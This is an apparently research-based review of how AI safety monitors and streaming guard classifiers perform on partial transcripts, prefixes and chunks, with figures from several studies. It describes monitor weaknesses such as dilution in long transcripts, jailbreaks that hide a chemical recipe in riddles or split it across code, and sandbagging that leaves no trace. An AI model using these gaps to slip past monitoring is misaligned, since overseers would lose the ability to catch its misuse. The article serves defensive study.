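# Do safety monitors trained on full transcripts work on excerpts, summaries and streamed fragments?

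## What a safety monitor reads and why the amount matters

A safety monitor is a classifier that reads what users and AI systems write and scores how likely it is to involve misuse or deception. For example, a user might coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a chemical weapon, or an AI agent might sandbag, deliberately doing worse at a task than it can. Companies run monitors alongside their models because training a model to refuse harmful requests is not robust enough, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. When a score passes a chosen threshold, the operator can cut the reply short, refuse the request or pass the conversation to a human reviewer.

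Developers usually train a monitor on finished text. A person, or now often another language model, reads a complete reply or conversation and labels it harmful or harmless, and the monitor learns to reproduce those labels. In use, the monitor may instead receive the first half of a reply that the chatbot is still writing, twenty messages from a session of several thousand, or a summary. Its accuracy on finished text is then a poor guide to its accuracy on these inputs.

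### Guard models, probes and prompted models

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned on labelled text to act as a classifier. Meta's Llama Guard is an early example. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one from the company Reflection AI. This model takes a user's request, with or without the assistant's reply, and returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm, without writing any text.

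A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations of the model it monitors. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a language model computes for every token (a word or part of a word) it processes. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because the monitored model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no cost. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the best of them roughly matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

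A general language model can also act as a monitor when prompted for a verdict. *Classifier Context Rot*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, gave frontier models the transcript of a coding session, a list of harmful behaviours to look for, and an instruction to begin the answer with true or false. This method requires no labelled data, and developers can change the policy by editing the prompt. But a second large model has to read everything, which according to Kramár and colleagues could double the cost if it is about as capable as the model being monitored.

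Guard models and probes are monitors trained on labelled examples of a particular length and format, whereas a prompted monitor has only its instructions. This difference affects how to explain a drop in accuracy. If a guard model trained on complete replies does badly on half-replies, the likely cause is the mismatch between training and use, and retraining may fix it. If a prompted monitor misses something in a long transcript, the problem is how the model handles long text, because it had no task-specific training that could differ from its use. Much of the evidence on deception comes from prompted monitors, so applying it to trained ones requires further argument.

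### Why operators accept partial text

The most familiar reason for having a monitor read partial text is delay. Chatbots stream their replies, displaying the text while they are still producing it. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Streaming vs Blocking* describes two options. By default, the software holds the reply back until every check has finished, and the user waits. In streaming mode, the text goes straight to the user while the checks run in parallel, with the stated risk that forbidden content "may briefly appear". A compromise is to check the reply repeatedly as it grows, which means the monitor must judge unfinished text. A correct verdict can still come too late. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes streaming as a series of irreversible releases, so a monitor has failed if it recognises a forbidden pattern just after the operator has sent the last piece of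 it, however accurate the monitor is on the finished document.

Limiting what a monitor reads also saves compute. Anthropic's first system of streaming classifiers, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. For agents that take hundreds of actions, a fresh check after every action would take far more, so *Classifier Context Rot* also tests monitors that run at only a sample of points in a session.

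The same study reports that transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, far more than many classifiers can accept. Even when a monitor can accept long text, training it on long text may be impractical. Kramár and colleagues found that doing so raised their training costs more than tenfold for similar results, so they trained their probes on short prompts and ran them on long ones, the reverse of the mismatch in streaming.

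Summaries also shorten the input, and they can keep the raw text of private conversations away from reviewers. But no downstream monitor can recover what the summariser leaves out.

Operators who deploy a classifier assume that future inputs will resemble the ones used to calibrate it, which *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) calls stationarity. All four practices make this assumption less reliable because the operator has changed the input, whereas the usual worry is that users will change their behaviour.

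### Units and label levels

A transcript is the complete record of a conversation or agent session, including the agent's calls to outside tools and their results. An exchange is one user prompt and the model's response. A prefix is everything from the start of a response or conversation up to some point. A chunk is a contiguous piece from anywhere in a transcript, and it may come with or without the text before it.

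The label level is the unit that a training label applies to, which can differ from the unit the monitor scores. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's successor to the system above, start from labels for entire exchanges, but their probe has to score every token as the response is generated. Other developers use finer labels. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, label individual words. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, mark the onset of harm, the first character of the earliest passage that makes a response unsafe, and treat every token before it as safe and every token from there on as unsafe. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Guard Vector*, cut Korean responses at 100, 200, 300 characters and so on, and label each prefix separately.

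| Monitor | What a training label covers | What the monitor scores in use |
|---|---|---|
| Ovalle and colleagues, guard model | One request or one response, with earlier turns as context | The same, in logged conversations |
| Kramár and colleagues, probe | A prompt, mostly short | A prompt of any length |
| Cunningham and colleagues, probe | An exchange | Each token as it appears |
| Li and colleagues, guard model | The response and each of its tokens | Each token as it appears |
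| Lenin and colleagues, guard model | Each token, safe before the onset and unsafe after | Each token as it appears |
| Lee and colleagues, prefix-trained guard model | A prefix | A prefix, every 100 characters |

### Counting the errors

Suppose 10,000 responses pass through a monitor and 100 of them are harmful. The monitor flags 80 of the harmful responses and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful responses it catches, is 80%, and its false negative rate, the share it misses, is 20%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless responses it flags, is 1%. Its precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful, is 80 out of 179, or 45%. Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 57%.

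On 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses, the same monitor would flag about one of the harmless ones, so its precision would jump to 99% and its F1 to 88%. Test sets are often balanced like this (one used by Lee and colleagues has 3,671 responses of each kind), but ordinary traffic is overwhelmingly harmless. The false positive rate is therefore usually more informative for an operator than precision or F1.

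Monitors with similar F1 scores can also perform very differently. Ovalle and colleagues compared their guard model with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model that they prompted to apply the same policy. On user requests, the guard model had an F1 score of 88.8% and the prompted model 88.5%. When they set each model's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe requests, the guard model caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and the prompted model caught 46.6%. They attribute the gap to the scores of prompted reasoning models clustering near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to trade false alarms against misses.

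When text arrives piece by piece, the timing of an alarm also matters. Offline evaluation scores the finished response once, while streaming evaluation scores it repeatedly as it grows. Streaming evaluation commonly uses an any-prefix rule, which counts the whole response as harmful once the monitor flags any prefix. Lenin and colleagues point to two errors that exist only in streaming: stopping a response that would have stayed safe, and raising the alarm after the user has already seen the harm. F1 counts the first error but not the second. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies the alarm for each harmful response as on time, late or missing. An alarm is on time if it comes no later than the end of the annotated unsafe passage.

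### How a change of unit causes errors

A label that is true of a whole text can be false of its parts. Li and colleagues collected about 12,700 harmful responses to harmful prompts and found that only 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words in them were harmful. The figure for words is low partly because they counted only nouns, verbs and other content words inside harmful sentences as harmful. The figure for sentences is the better guide, though it depends on the language model that did the labelling. It implies that giving each sentence the label of the whole response would mislabel more than half of them. Kavumba and colleagues point out that copying the final label back to the opening words of a response would teach a monitor that "I", "The" and "This" are dangerous.

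Developers can label the opening of a response by what it already contains or by what is likely to follow. Lenin and colleagues give the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which might lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. Judged only by what it already contains, this opening is safe. Kavumba and colleagues prefer to label by what is likely to follow, and would give "To build a bomb, first you must" a high score before any instruction has appeared. These are different tasks, so a monitor trained for one can look bad on a test of the other. Even a simple word filter's result can change as more text arrives. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* notes that a rule for the whole word "cat" matches a prefix ending in those three letters, but stops matching if the next letter is an "s".

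Repeated checking causes a separate problem. Take a monitor with a false positive rate of 1% and let it check a harmless response 20 times as the text grows. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%. If the checks always agree with one another, it stays at 1%. Consecutive prefixes share most of their text, so real monitors ought to fall somewhere between, and where exactly is a matter for measurement. One thing does follow from logic alone. Under the any-prefix rule, the finished response is itself the last prefix, so a monitor that flags it offline will also have flagged it in streaming. At a fixed threshold, repeated checks can only add flags. Recall cannot fall and neither can the false positive rate, which means that a monitor whose F1 gets worse under this rule has got worse through false alarms. (A rule that demands several flags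 before it acts gives up this guarantee in exchange for fewer interruptions.)

A monitor can also miss a harmful passage because the text around it is long. Many probes score every token and then combine, or pool, the scores into one. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score +4 each, all other tokens score −1, and the monitor flags any text with a mean above zero. In a text of 200 tokens, the mean is (50 × 4 − 150) / 200 = +0.25, and the monitor flags it. At 250 tokens, the mean falls to zero and the monitor no longer flags the text. At 100,000 tokens, the mean is −0.9975, almost the same as the −1 for a text with no harmful tokens.

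Taking the maximum instead of the mean gives +4 in both texts, but the maximum depends on one token, and a long text has more chances to contain a harmless token with an unusually high score. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless 200-token text triggers a false alarm 0.2% of the time and a harmless 100,000-token text 63% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues averaged scores over a sliding window of neighbouring tokens so that a single stray value would not cause a whole exchange to be flagged. Developers of probes have mostly turned to rules like this, which fall between the mean and the maximum.

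Finally, the evidence of harm may be outside the piece the monitor reads. In one attack that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the user poses a riddle about capturing "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", and the model replies in similar imagery. The reply looks like whimsical prose unless it is read with the riddle, whose clues identify hydrogen and salt and reveal a recipe for hydrochloric acid. Other attackers told the model to call reagents "food flavorings", or scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program for the model to reassemble. Training on replies alone would not make a classifier reliable here, because the same reply could be innocent after a different prompt.

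Sometimes even a complete transcript lacks the evidence a monitor needs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns in its documentation of *MALT* (2025), a dataset of agent transcripts with labelled misbehaviour, that some sandbagging probably leaves no trace in a transcript. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tests monitors on artificial agent sessions whose text carries no information about what they have to detect. Accuracy stayed at chance, between 49.6% and 50.3%, for sessions of 2 to 64 turns. When the experimenters added the missing evidence, session length began to matter for some monitors. Two of seven monitors that were almost perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, a drop that nothing in their short-session results would have predicted.

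### Why a smaller piece can help

Unlike most of these mechanisms, dilution makes a monitor less reliable when it reads too much rather than too little. It affects prompted models as well as probes, although prompted models aren't programmed to average over what they read. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. The models could find an obvious attack planted in a long session when the transcript was cut off immediately after it. The text fit in the context window in both cases, so the extra text itself seems to have caused the misses.

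Cutting a transcript into chunks is the natural response. *Using chunked monitoring to detect deception*, a small project on METR's dataset, gave GPT-4.1 mini the same instructions for whole transcripts and for chunks of 20 messages, and took the highest chunk score. Chunking caught many cases of sandbagging that the same model had missed when it read the whole transcript. The project suggests, but did not directly measure, that this is because the evidence clusters in a few turns and a chunk isolates it from thousands of distracting tokens. Taking the highest of many scores would raise recall anyway, for the same reason that repeated checks do, but in this experiment the chunked monitor raised no false alarms, though it still missed some cases.

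Something other than distraction may explain why less text sometimes gives better results. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tested whether guards could predict policy violations from only the first one to five steps of an agent's work. For nearly all the models, performance fell as steps were added. Five steps is still a short excerpt, so length alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The result is also a reason not to assume that accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of evidence.

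### What a fair test needs

A comparison of accuracy on full transcripts with accuracy on excerpts is weak evidence about causes, because several mechanisms can act at once. At a minimum, both figures have to come from the same items, since long transcripts differ from short ones in more than length. In the chunking project, for example, both ways of monitoring did better on longer transcripts when the agent refused to work, but no other category showed that pattern. Comparing different short and long transcripts could therefore have made length look helpful or harmful, depending on the mix of categories. *Classifier Context Rot* avoids this problem by taking a transcript with a known attack and padding it.

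The threshold also has to stay the same, at least at first, because an operator who moves a monitor to a new unit normally keeps the old threshold. A second measurement, with a new threshold set to give an equal false positive rate on both units, is useful because it shows whether the monitor can still separate harmful text from harmless text at all. In the example with 50 harmful tokens, a threshold of −0.999 would in principle distinguish the long harmful text from a long harmless one, whose mean is exactly −1. With real scores, ordinary variation between texts would probably be much larger than the difference of 0.0025.

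The control that studies most often omit is a monitor trained on the smaller unit. Without it, nobody can tell whether a monitor fails on prefixes because they contain too little evidence or because it was never trained on unfinished text. Lee and colleagues come close to the full design. They fine-tuned two versions of one model, one on complete responses and the other on prefixes, and tested both on the same responses at a threshold of 0.5. Going from offline to streaming evaluation raised the false positive rate from 0.93% to 38.95% for the version trained on complete responses, but only from 0.82% to 1.14% for the version trained on prefixes. So the prefixes contained enough information. The number of checks doesn't explain the jump either. The test set contains only about two and a half prefixes per response, so a 0.93% error rate per check would produce a false positive rate below 3%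 even if every false alarm fell on a different response. The first version must therefore have been wrong far more often per check on unfinished text than on finished text.

This control has no exact equivalent for prompted monitors. The closest option is to run one model on both units with the same instructions and threshold, as the chunking project did. That can show which unit works better for that model, but not whether training on the smaller unit would have removed the difference.

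## Full-response classifiers tested on unfinished responses

Two experiments from 2025 each tested a classifier trained on complete responses on incomplete ones, and compared it with a similar classifier trained on incomplete text. Lee and colleagues, at the Korean telecoms company KT, worked in Korean, and Li and colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, worked in English. In both experiments, the classifiers trained on complete responses still caught at least 90% of harmful responses when given them piece by piece, but they also flagged between 9% and 80% of harmless ones.

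### One Korean guard model, trained two ways

Lee and colleagues wanted a Korean guard model without training one from scratch. They subtracted the weights of Llama 3.1 from those of Llama Guard 3, which Meta had made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, and added the difference to a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Korean. The resulting model already works as a Korean guard model. They then fine-tuned one version of it on complete responses (the full-text version below) and another on prefixes (the prefix version). The training data left out the users' questions, so neither version could learn to base its early verdicts on the prompt.

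They built the training prefixes in steps of 100 characters and labelled every prefix of a safe response as safe. They labelled a prefix of an unsafe response as safe if it ended before the first harmful content, and as unsafe otherwise. They discarded responses whose labels switched from safe to unsafe and back again, along with unsafe responses in which no prefix was detectably harmful. Cutting responses into prefixes shifts the balance between the classes because long responses yield more prefixes than short ones, so they discarded prefixes from the larger class until the two were about equal. This turned 10,099 responses into 29,547 prefixes, 14,770 safe and 14,777 unsafe.

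The streaming test uses the same 100-character steps and the any-prefix rule, with a threshold of 0.5 for the fine-tuned versions. Lee and colleagues ran it on an in-house set of 7,342 responses and on Kor Ethical QA, a public set of 29,146. Each set is half safe and half unsafe. All figures in the table are percentages, with the offline result before the arrow and the streaming result after it.

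| Monitor | Test set | F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-text version | In-house | 98.84 → 83.61 | 0.93 → 38.95 | 1.39 → 0.19 |
| Full-text version | Kor Ethical QA | 98.19 → 71.54 | 2.92 → 79.50 | 0.74 → 0.03 |
| Prefix version | In-house | 98.38 → 98.36 | 0.82 → 1.14 | 2.40 → 2.12 |
| Prefix version | Kor Ethical QA | 97.75 → 97.79 | 0.46 → 0.87 | 3.96 → 3.49 |
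| Korean guard before fine-tuning | In-house | 91.62 → 92.52 | 0.41 → 2.56 | 15.12 → 11.71 |
| Korean guard before fine-tuning | Kor Ethical QA | 94.80 → 94.72 | 0.37 → 4.72 | 9.56 → 5.78 |
| Llama Guard 3 | In-house | 82.05 → 85.64 | 0.08 → 0.54 | 30.37 → 24.71 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Kor Ethical QA | 83.29 → 86.45 | 0.03 → 1.84 | 28.61 → 22.47 |

The full-text version loses 15 points of F1 on one set and 27 on the other, while the prefix version changes by at most 0.04 points. On finished text, however, the prefix version scores about half a point lower, and on Kor Ethical QA it misses 3.96% of harmful responses, compared with 0.74% for the full-text version. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks responses sentence by sentence and is trained on complete conversations first, then on prefixes. This order might preserve more of the accuracy on finished text.

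### The any-prefix rule can only add flags

In every row of the table, streaming raises the false positive rate and lowers the false negative rate. The reverse cannot happen as long as the monitor applies the same threshold to every prefix. The last prefix is the finished response, so streaming flags everything that offline evaluation flags. This reasoning applies to many published results because the any-prefix rule is common. *NExT-Guard* (2026), for instance, counts an example as unsafe if the monitor triggers at any time.

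Readers can use the same fact to estimate false positive rates from papers that publish only a combined figure. In their main results, Lee and colleagues report the balanced error rate, which is the average of the false positive and false negative rates. For the full-text version on the in-house set, it rose from 1.16% offline to 19.57% in streaming, so the two streaming rates add up to 39.14%. The offline rates add up to 2.32%, so the offline false negative rate was at most 2.32%, and streaming cannot have raised it. The streaming false positive rate was therefore between 36.82% and 39.14%. On Kor Ethical QA, where the balanced error rate rose from 1.83% to 39.77%, the same steps give a range of 75.88% to 79.54%. The paper's appendix reports the actual rates as 38.95% and 79.50%, near the top of each range because the full-text version missed almost nothing in streaming.

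The change looks worse in counts than in F1 scores. On the in-house set, the full-text version caught about 44 more harmful responses in streaming than offline, but raised about 1,400 more false alarms. Half the responses in the set are harmful, which makes precision higher than it would be if harmful responses were rarer. If 1% were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, 52% of the full-text version's flags would be correct offline and 2.5% in streaming, compared with 46% for the prefix version in streaming.

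### Why Llama Guard 3 improves

Llama Guard 3 gained 3.59 and 3.16 points of F1 from the same rule, without any training on prefixes. It flags very little Korean text, and offline it missed about 30% of harmful responses while almost never raising a false alarm. Extra flags can fix many misses in a monitor that flags so little. On the in-house set, streaming added about 208 correct flags and 17 false alarms.

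Extra flags raise F1 exactly when the share of them that are correct exceeds half of the old F1. This follows from the definition of F1 as 2 × TP / (TP + FP + P), where TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and P the number of harmful responses. A new correct flag adds 2 to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, while a new false alarm adds 1 to the denominator only. For Llama Guard 3 on the in-house set, 92% of the new flags were correct, far above the 41% threshold. For the full-text version, the share was 3% and the threshold was 49%. For the Korean guard before fine-tuning, about 46.5% of the new flags on Kor Ethical QA were correct, just below the 47.4% threshold, so its F1 fell by 0.08 points.

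The gain for Llama Guard 3 therefore depends on the test set as much as on the monitor. In traffic where 1% of responses are harmful, the same error rates would give it an F1 of 78% offline and 66% in streaming, so streaming would lower its score instead of raising it. Lee and colleagues also tested it on 108 harmless responses that contain alarming words, such as instructions for gutting a fish. It passed 99.1% of them offline and 88.9% in streaming.

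The contrast between cautious monitors and small fine-tuned ones appears in English too. In *Kelp*, an Alibaba study, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared F1 on finished responses with F1 when a single flagged token was enough to flag the whole response. On responses to prompts from the WildGuard dataset, the single-token rule raised F1 from 0.48 to 0.56 for Llama Guard 3 and from 0.43 to 0.64 for Google's ShieldGemma. It lowered F1 for three small classifiers: RoBERTa from 0.80 to 0.77, DeBERTa from 0.78 to 0.72 and T5 from 0.71 to 0.41. On some of the study's other datasets, F1 for RoBERTa and DeBERTa hardly changed or rose slightly, so a classifier can sometimes work well on streamed responses without special training.

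### Whether prefix training explains the Korean result

The full-text and prefix versions started from the same weights, but their training differed in other ways. The prefix version had about three times as many examples, and half of them were safe, compared with 62% of the full-text version's examples. That larger share of safe examples should, if anything, have made the full-text version flag less.

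The comparison is harder to interpret for harmless responses that contain alarming words. Lee and colleagues added about 900 training examples to teach their models not to flag such responses, but in the results for the 108 test responses, they label the full-text version as trained without these examples. That version passed 90.7% of the test responses offline and 26.9% in streaming, while the prefix version passed 99.1% and 98.1%. The missing examples may well explain the 8-point gap on finished text. They are a poor explanation for the full-text version's further 64-point drop in streaming, because even the prefix version received these examples as complete responses, which could hardly have taught it to tolerate incomplete ones.

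The effect of step size also suggests that unfinished text caused the errors. When Lee and colleagues checked every 50 characters instead of every 100, the full-text version's false positive rate rose to 75.65% on the in-house set and 96.67% on Kor Ethical QA. The prefix version, trained on 100-character steps, stayed at 1.50% and 1.41%. Most responses in Kor Ethical QA are short, so the set contains only about 20,500 unfinished prefixes at 100-character steps. Streaming added about 11,160 false alarms there, each requiring at least one wrongly flagged unfinished prefix. The full-text version therefore wrongly flagged more than half of the unfinished prefixes in the set.

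Why it did so is less clear. Both test sets consist of answers to questions about subjects such as violence and drugs, which even a safe answer has to mention. Lenin and colleagues note that harmful and harmless responses on such topics share much of their vocabulary, so a monitor needs to see how that vocabulary is used. In Korean this may come late, because the verb comes at the end of the sentence, usually along with any negation. A cut after 100 characters can separate the name of a drug from the refusal to explain how to make it. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the effect should be somewhat smaller in English.

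The short responses also limit what can be concluded about the prefix version. The in-house set has about 2.5 prefixes per response and Kor Ethical QA about 1.7, whereas a 2,000-character chatbot reply would have 20. The prefix version's false alarms do accumulate with repeated checks, though from a very low base. Its false positive rate on Kor Ethical QA was 0.46% offline, 0.87% with checks every 100 characters and 1.41% with checks every 50. Whether the rate would stay near 1% over a long reply is untested.

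### Streaming Content Monitor

Li and colleagues tested much longer responses and checked them after every token. Their dataset, FineHarm, combines nine models' responses to WildGuard prompts with new responses from a Llama model stripped of its safety training. Three moderation tools labelled the new responses by majority vote. A language model then labelled every sentence, and a part-of-speech tagger picked out the content words in the harmful sentences. In "Find the victim's email address", from a set of hacking instructions, "victim", "email" and "address" would all count as harmful, though they would not in a harmless sentence.

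FineHarm has about 29,000 labelled responses, and Li and colleagues used 80% of them to train a guard model called Streaming Content Monitor, which reads the prompt and the response so far and scores each token as it arrives. Its training minimises a loss with three parts:

L = α · L_tok + (1 − α) · L_hol + β · L_logic

The token loss, L_tok, compares each token's score with its label. The holistic loss, L_hol, applies to a second scorer, which predicts the label of the whole response from the model's internal representation of the last token. This is meant to give the shared part of the network some information about where a response is heading. The logic loss, L_logic, links the outputs of the two scorers. It equals −log(1 − h + h × m), where h is the score for the response and m is the highest score of any token. If h = 0.9 and m = 0.2, so that the response scores as harmful but no token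 does, the loss is 1.27. Raising m to 0.9 cuts it to 0.09.

The logic loss works in one direction only. It is just 0.01 for a harmless response containing a suspicious token (h = 0.1, m = 0.9). This should push the monitor towards more flags, and it did. Without the logic loss, the largest model caught 92.36% of harmful responses instead of 97.19%, and passed slightly more of the harmless ones. After training, Li and colleagues discard the response scorer and keep the token scorer.

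In use, the monitor stops a response once k tokens have scored at or above a threshold θ. With k = 1, this is the any-prefix rule. A higher k avoids stopping a response for one stray high score but lets more harmful text through before the stop.

For comparison, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary classifiers on the same dataset using only the label of each complete response. They used ModernBERT, a small model that reads text in both directions, and three sizes of Qwen2.5. They ran each classifier once on the finished response (full detection) and then on the growing response after every token (partial detection), with the same kind of stopping rule. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses. The arrows in this table run from full to partial detection.

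| Base model | Macro F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate | Macro F1 of Streaming Content Monitor, same base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 0.4B | 96.44 → 93.21 | 3.08 → 9.30 | 4.05 → 3.54 | not built |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 95.74 → 88.77 | 3.20 → 12.43 | 5.46 → 9.43 | 95.64 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 98.19 → 87.79 | 1.85 → 20.81 | 1.72 → 1.33 | 97.91 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 92.75 → 78.60 | 6.71 → 36.82 | 7.72 → 1.56 | 97.45 |

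Most of the drop in performance again comes from false alarms. The 7B classifier passed 93.29% of harmless responses when it read them whole and 63.18% when it read them as they grew. The smallest Qwen model also missed more harmful responses in partial detection than when it read whole responses. This was possible because Li and colleagues required five flagged tokens for this model. It could not have happened under the any-prefix rule with an unchanged threshold.

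The 1.5B row is a fairer guide than the 7B row. At 1.5B, the ordinary classifier lost 10.4 points on unfinished text, while Streaming Content Monitor came within 0.3 points of full detection. The comparison is most dramatic at 7B, where Li and colleagues point out that their monitor beats full detection. But the 7B classifier did worse on finished responses than the 1.5B one, which suggests that its fine-tuning went badly.

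### Thresholds

One objection to both experiments is that an operator would raise the threshold when moving a monitor to unfinished text. Lee and colleagues kept theirs at 0.5 in the main comparison but varied it in an appendix. They report there that offline results stay stable over a wide range of thresholds, while streaming recall falls sharply above 0.5. This is hard to reconcile with their stopping rule, under which streaming can only add flags to those raised offline at the same threshold, so its recall cannot collapse while offline recall holds steady. Perhaps the appendix's curves treat each prefix as a separate test item. Either way, they do not show whether a higher threshold would have made the full-text version work on unfinished responses.

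Li and colleagues tuned each model by trying thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 and values of k from 1 to 10, then choosing the combination with the best macro F1. They chose thresholds of 0.6 or 0.7 and k = 4 for Streaming Content Monitor. For the ordinary 7B classifier they chose 0.9 and k = 10, the strictest setting they tried, and it still flagged 37% of harmless responses. Since this setting was at the edge of the range, a wider search might have found a better one, and the 19-point gap between the two 7B monitors is probably overstated. The 1.5B classifier and ModernBERT also did best at this setting. Tuning clearly helps less than retraining did, but it is unknown how much of the loss tuning could recover.

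### What the fine-grained labels contribute

Li and colleagues' comparison of labelling methods suggests that training on every token matters more than the word-level labels they present as a central part of their solution. The ordinary 1.5B classifier reached a macro F1 of 87.79 in partial detection. The 1.5B version of Streaming Content Monitor scored 95.38 when they gave each token the label of the whole response, and 97.91 with part-of-speech labels, so the whole-response labels delivered three quarters of the improvement. More elaborate labels could also lower the score, which was 92.76 when GPT-4o-mini picked out the harmful words.

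Copying the label of a harmful response to its opening words causes fewer false alarms than one might expect, because the same openings also occur in harmless responses, where they are labeled harmless. A model trained on both learns roughly how often a given opening leads to harm, which is close to the forecasting that Kavumba and colleagues train for directly. An opening that leads to harm half the time gets a score near 0.5, below the thresholds Li and colleagues chose.

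The *Kelp* experiments isolate the effect of training more cleanly, because Li, Wu and colleagues kept the data and the design of one probe fixed and changed only the loss. The ordinary loss uses the last token of each response, which they argue teaches the probe to be right only at the end. Their replacement trains the probe's scores towards harmless on the first ten tokens and towards the response's label on the last ten, and it discourages scores that jump around or fall along the way. It needs no labels for individual words or sentences. On the WildGuard prompts, F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.83 in streaming but only from 0.843 to 0.846 on finished responses, so a test on finished responses alone would have missed the improvement. On three other datasets the streaming gain was between 0.02 and 0.07, and with a simpler probe the new loss made streaming on WildGuard worse, so the benefit depends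 on the probe and the data.

FineHarm may also be too easy to show how much good labels help. In *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), researchers at Ant Group inspected FineHarm's token labels by hand and found "substantial noise". They measured AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one, and all nine monitors they tested reached between 0.987 and 0.996 on FineHarm. One of the nine was a probe trained by giving every token its response's label and equal weight. It picked out harmful tokens in FineHarm almost as well as their own probe, with an AUC of 0.947 against 0.955. The gap widened to 0.918 against 0.960 on a benchmark they built and checked by hand, where many harmful responses begin with a safe passage.

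Li and colleagues' headline results count only whether the monitor classified each response correctly, so noise in the word labels cannot have inflated them. The selection of responses is more of a concern, because they kept a harmless response only if the labelling model found every sentence in it harmless. They collected 29,564 harmless responses, and the finished dataset contains 16,245. If this filter accounts for most of the difference, it removed many of the responses most likely to cause false alarms, such as a history of a terrorist attack or a summary of a crime novel. The real false positive rates would then be higher than reported for all the monitors in the table, including the purpose-built one.

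Streaming Content Monitor stops harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average, and about half of them within the first 10%. Li and colleagues found that harmful words are spread roughly evenly through the responses, and the Ant Group researchers observe that harm usually begins near the start in existing safety datasets, so the monitor can stop a response early without having anticipated the harm. A harmful response in FineHarm has about 416 words, a third of them labelled harmful. If the harmful words are evenly spread, a stop at 18% comes after about 75 words, some 25 of them harmful. The monitor also sees the prompt, and nearly all the harmful responses in the dataset answer harmful prompts, so some early stops may be due more to the prompt than to the response.

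Finally, both experiments draw their training and test data from similar sources. When Li and colleagues tested the 7B version of Streaming Content Monitor on ToxicChat, a benchmark it had not been trained on, its macro F1 was 70.08, compared with 97.45 on FineHarm. It beat the two older classifiers they also tested, but caught only 43% of the harmful examples.

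## Guards trained to judge a response as it is written

The Korean and English experiments show that training on unfinished text removes most of the false alarms that full-text classifiers raise on it. Several teams have since designed guards specifically for streaming. These guards differ mainly in whether they are trained to judge if an unfinished response is already harmful or to predict how harmful it is likely to become. They also differ in how often they give a verdict and in whether an alarm is double-checked before the response is stopped.

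### Qwen3Guard's two versions

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes two guards built on the same family of language models. Qwen3Guard-Gen, the generative version, reads a finished prompt or response and writes a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe, along with a category of harm. The team trained it on 1.19 million examples. Operators can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

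Qwen3Guard-Stream is a Qwen3 model with two small classifiers, called heads, attached to its last layer. It outputs their classifications instead of generating text. One head judges the user's prompt at its final token, and the other judges the response after every token. The model keeps its earlier computations, so each new token takes only one more step. The generative version would have to reprocess the whole response at every check.

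The response head needs a label for every token, but people rarely agree on the exact word at which a response turns harmful. The team made the labels automatically, starting from responses already labelled unsafe or controversial as a whole. For each prefix of such a response, several language models write continuations, and Qwen3Guard-Gen judges each completed version. If it judges at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, the prefix counts as unsafe on the first test. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, then judges the prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what comes next. The boundary is the first token at which the prefix is unsafe on both tests. As in HaloGuard 2.0, the tokens before the boundary are labelled safe, and the rest take the label of the whole response.

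The judge is needed because sampling alone would often put the boundary too early. Language models may continue a harmless opening in a harmful way, whatever its last word is.

### How much accuracy the streaming version loses

The team tested both versions on the same benchmarks. The generative version read finished responses, while the streaming version read them token by token and flagged a response once two consecutive tokens scored as harmful. The table gives average F1 as generative → streaming.

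| Model size | English prompts | English responses | Chinese responses | Responses in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 88.1 → 86.3 | 82.0 → 79.2 | 84.9 → 81.9 | 74.2 → 70.6 |
| 4B | 89.3 → 89.1 | 83.7 → 81.8 | 87.3 → 84.9 | 78.1 → 75.5 |
| 8B | 90.0 → 88.3 | 83.9 → 81.1 | 87.1 → 85.0 | 77.6 → 75.8 |

The loss is around two points according to the report, and it averages 2.6 points across the nine response comparisons. These averages use the better of the strict-mode and loose-mode scores on each benchmark, but an operator could not know in advance which mode would score better. Kavumba and colleagues used only strict mode when they averaged the 8B results on six English response benchmarks, and got 83.6 for the generative version and 80.4 for the streaming one.

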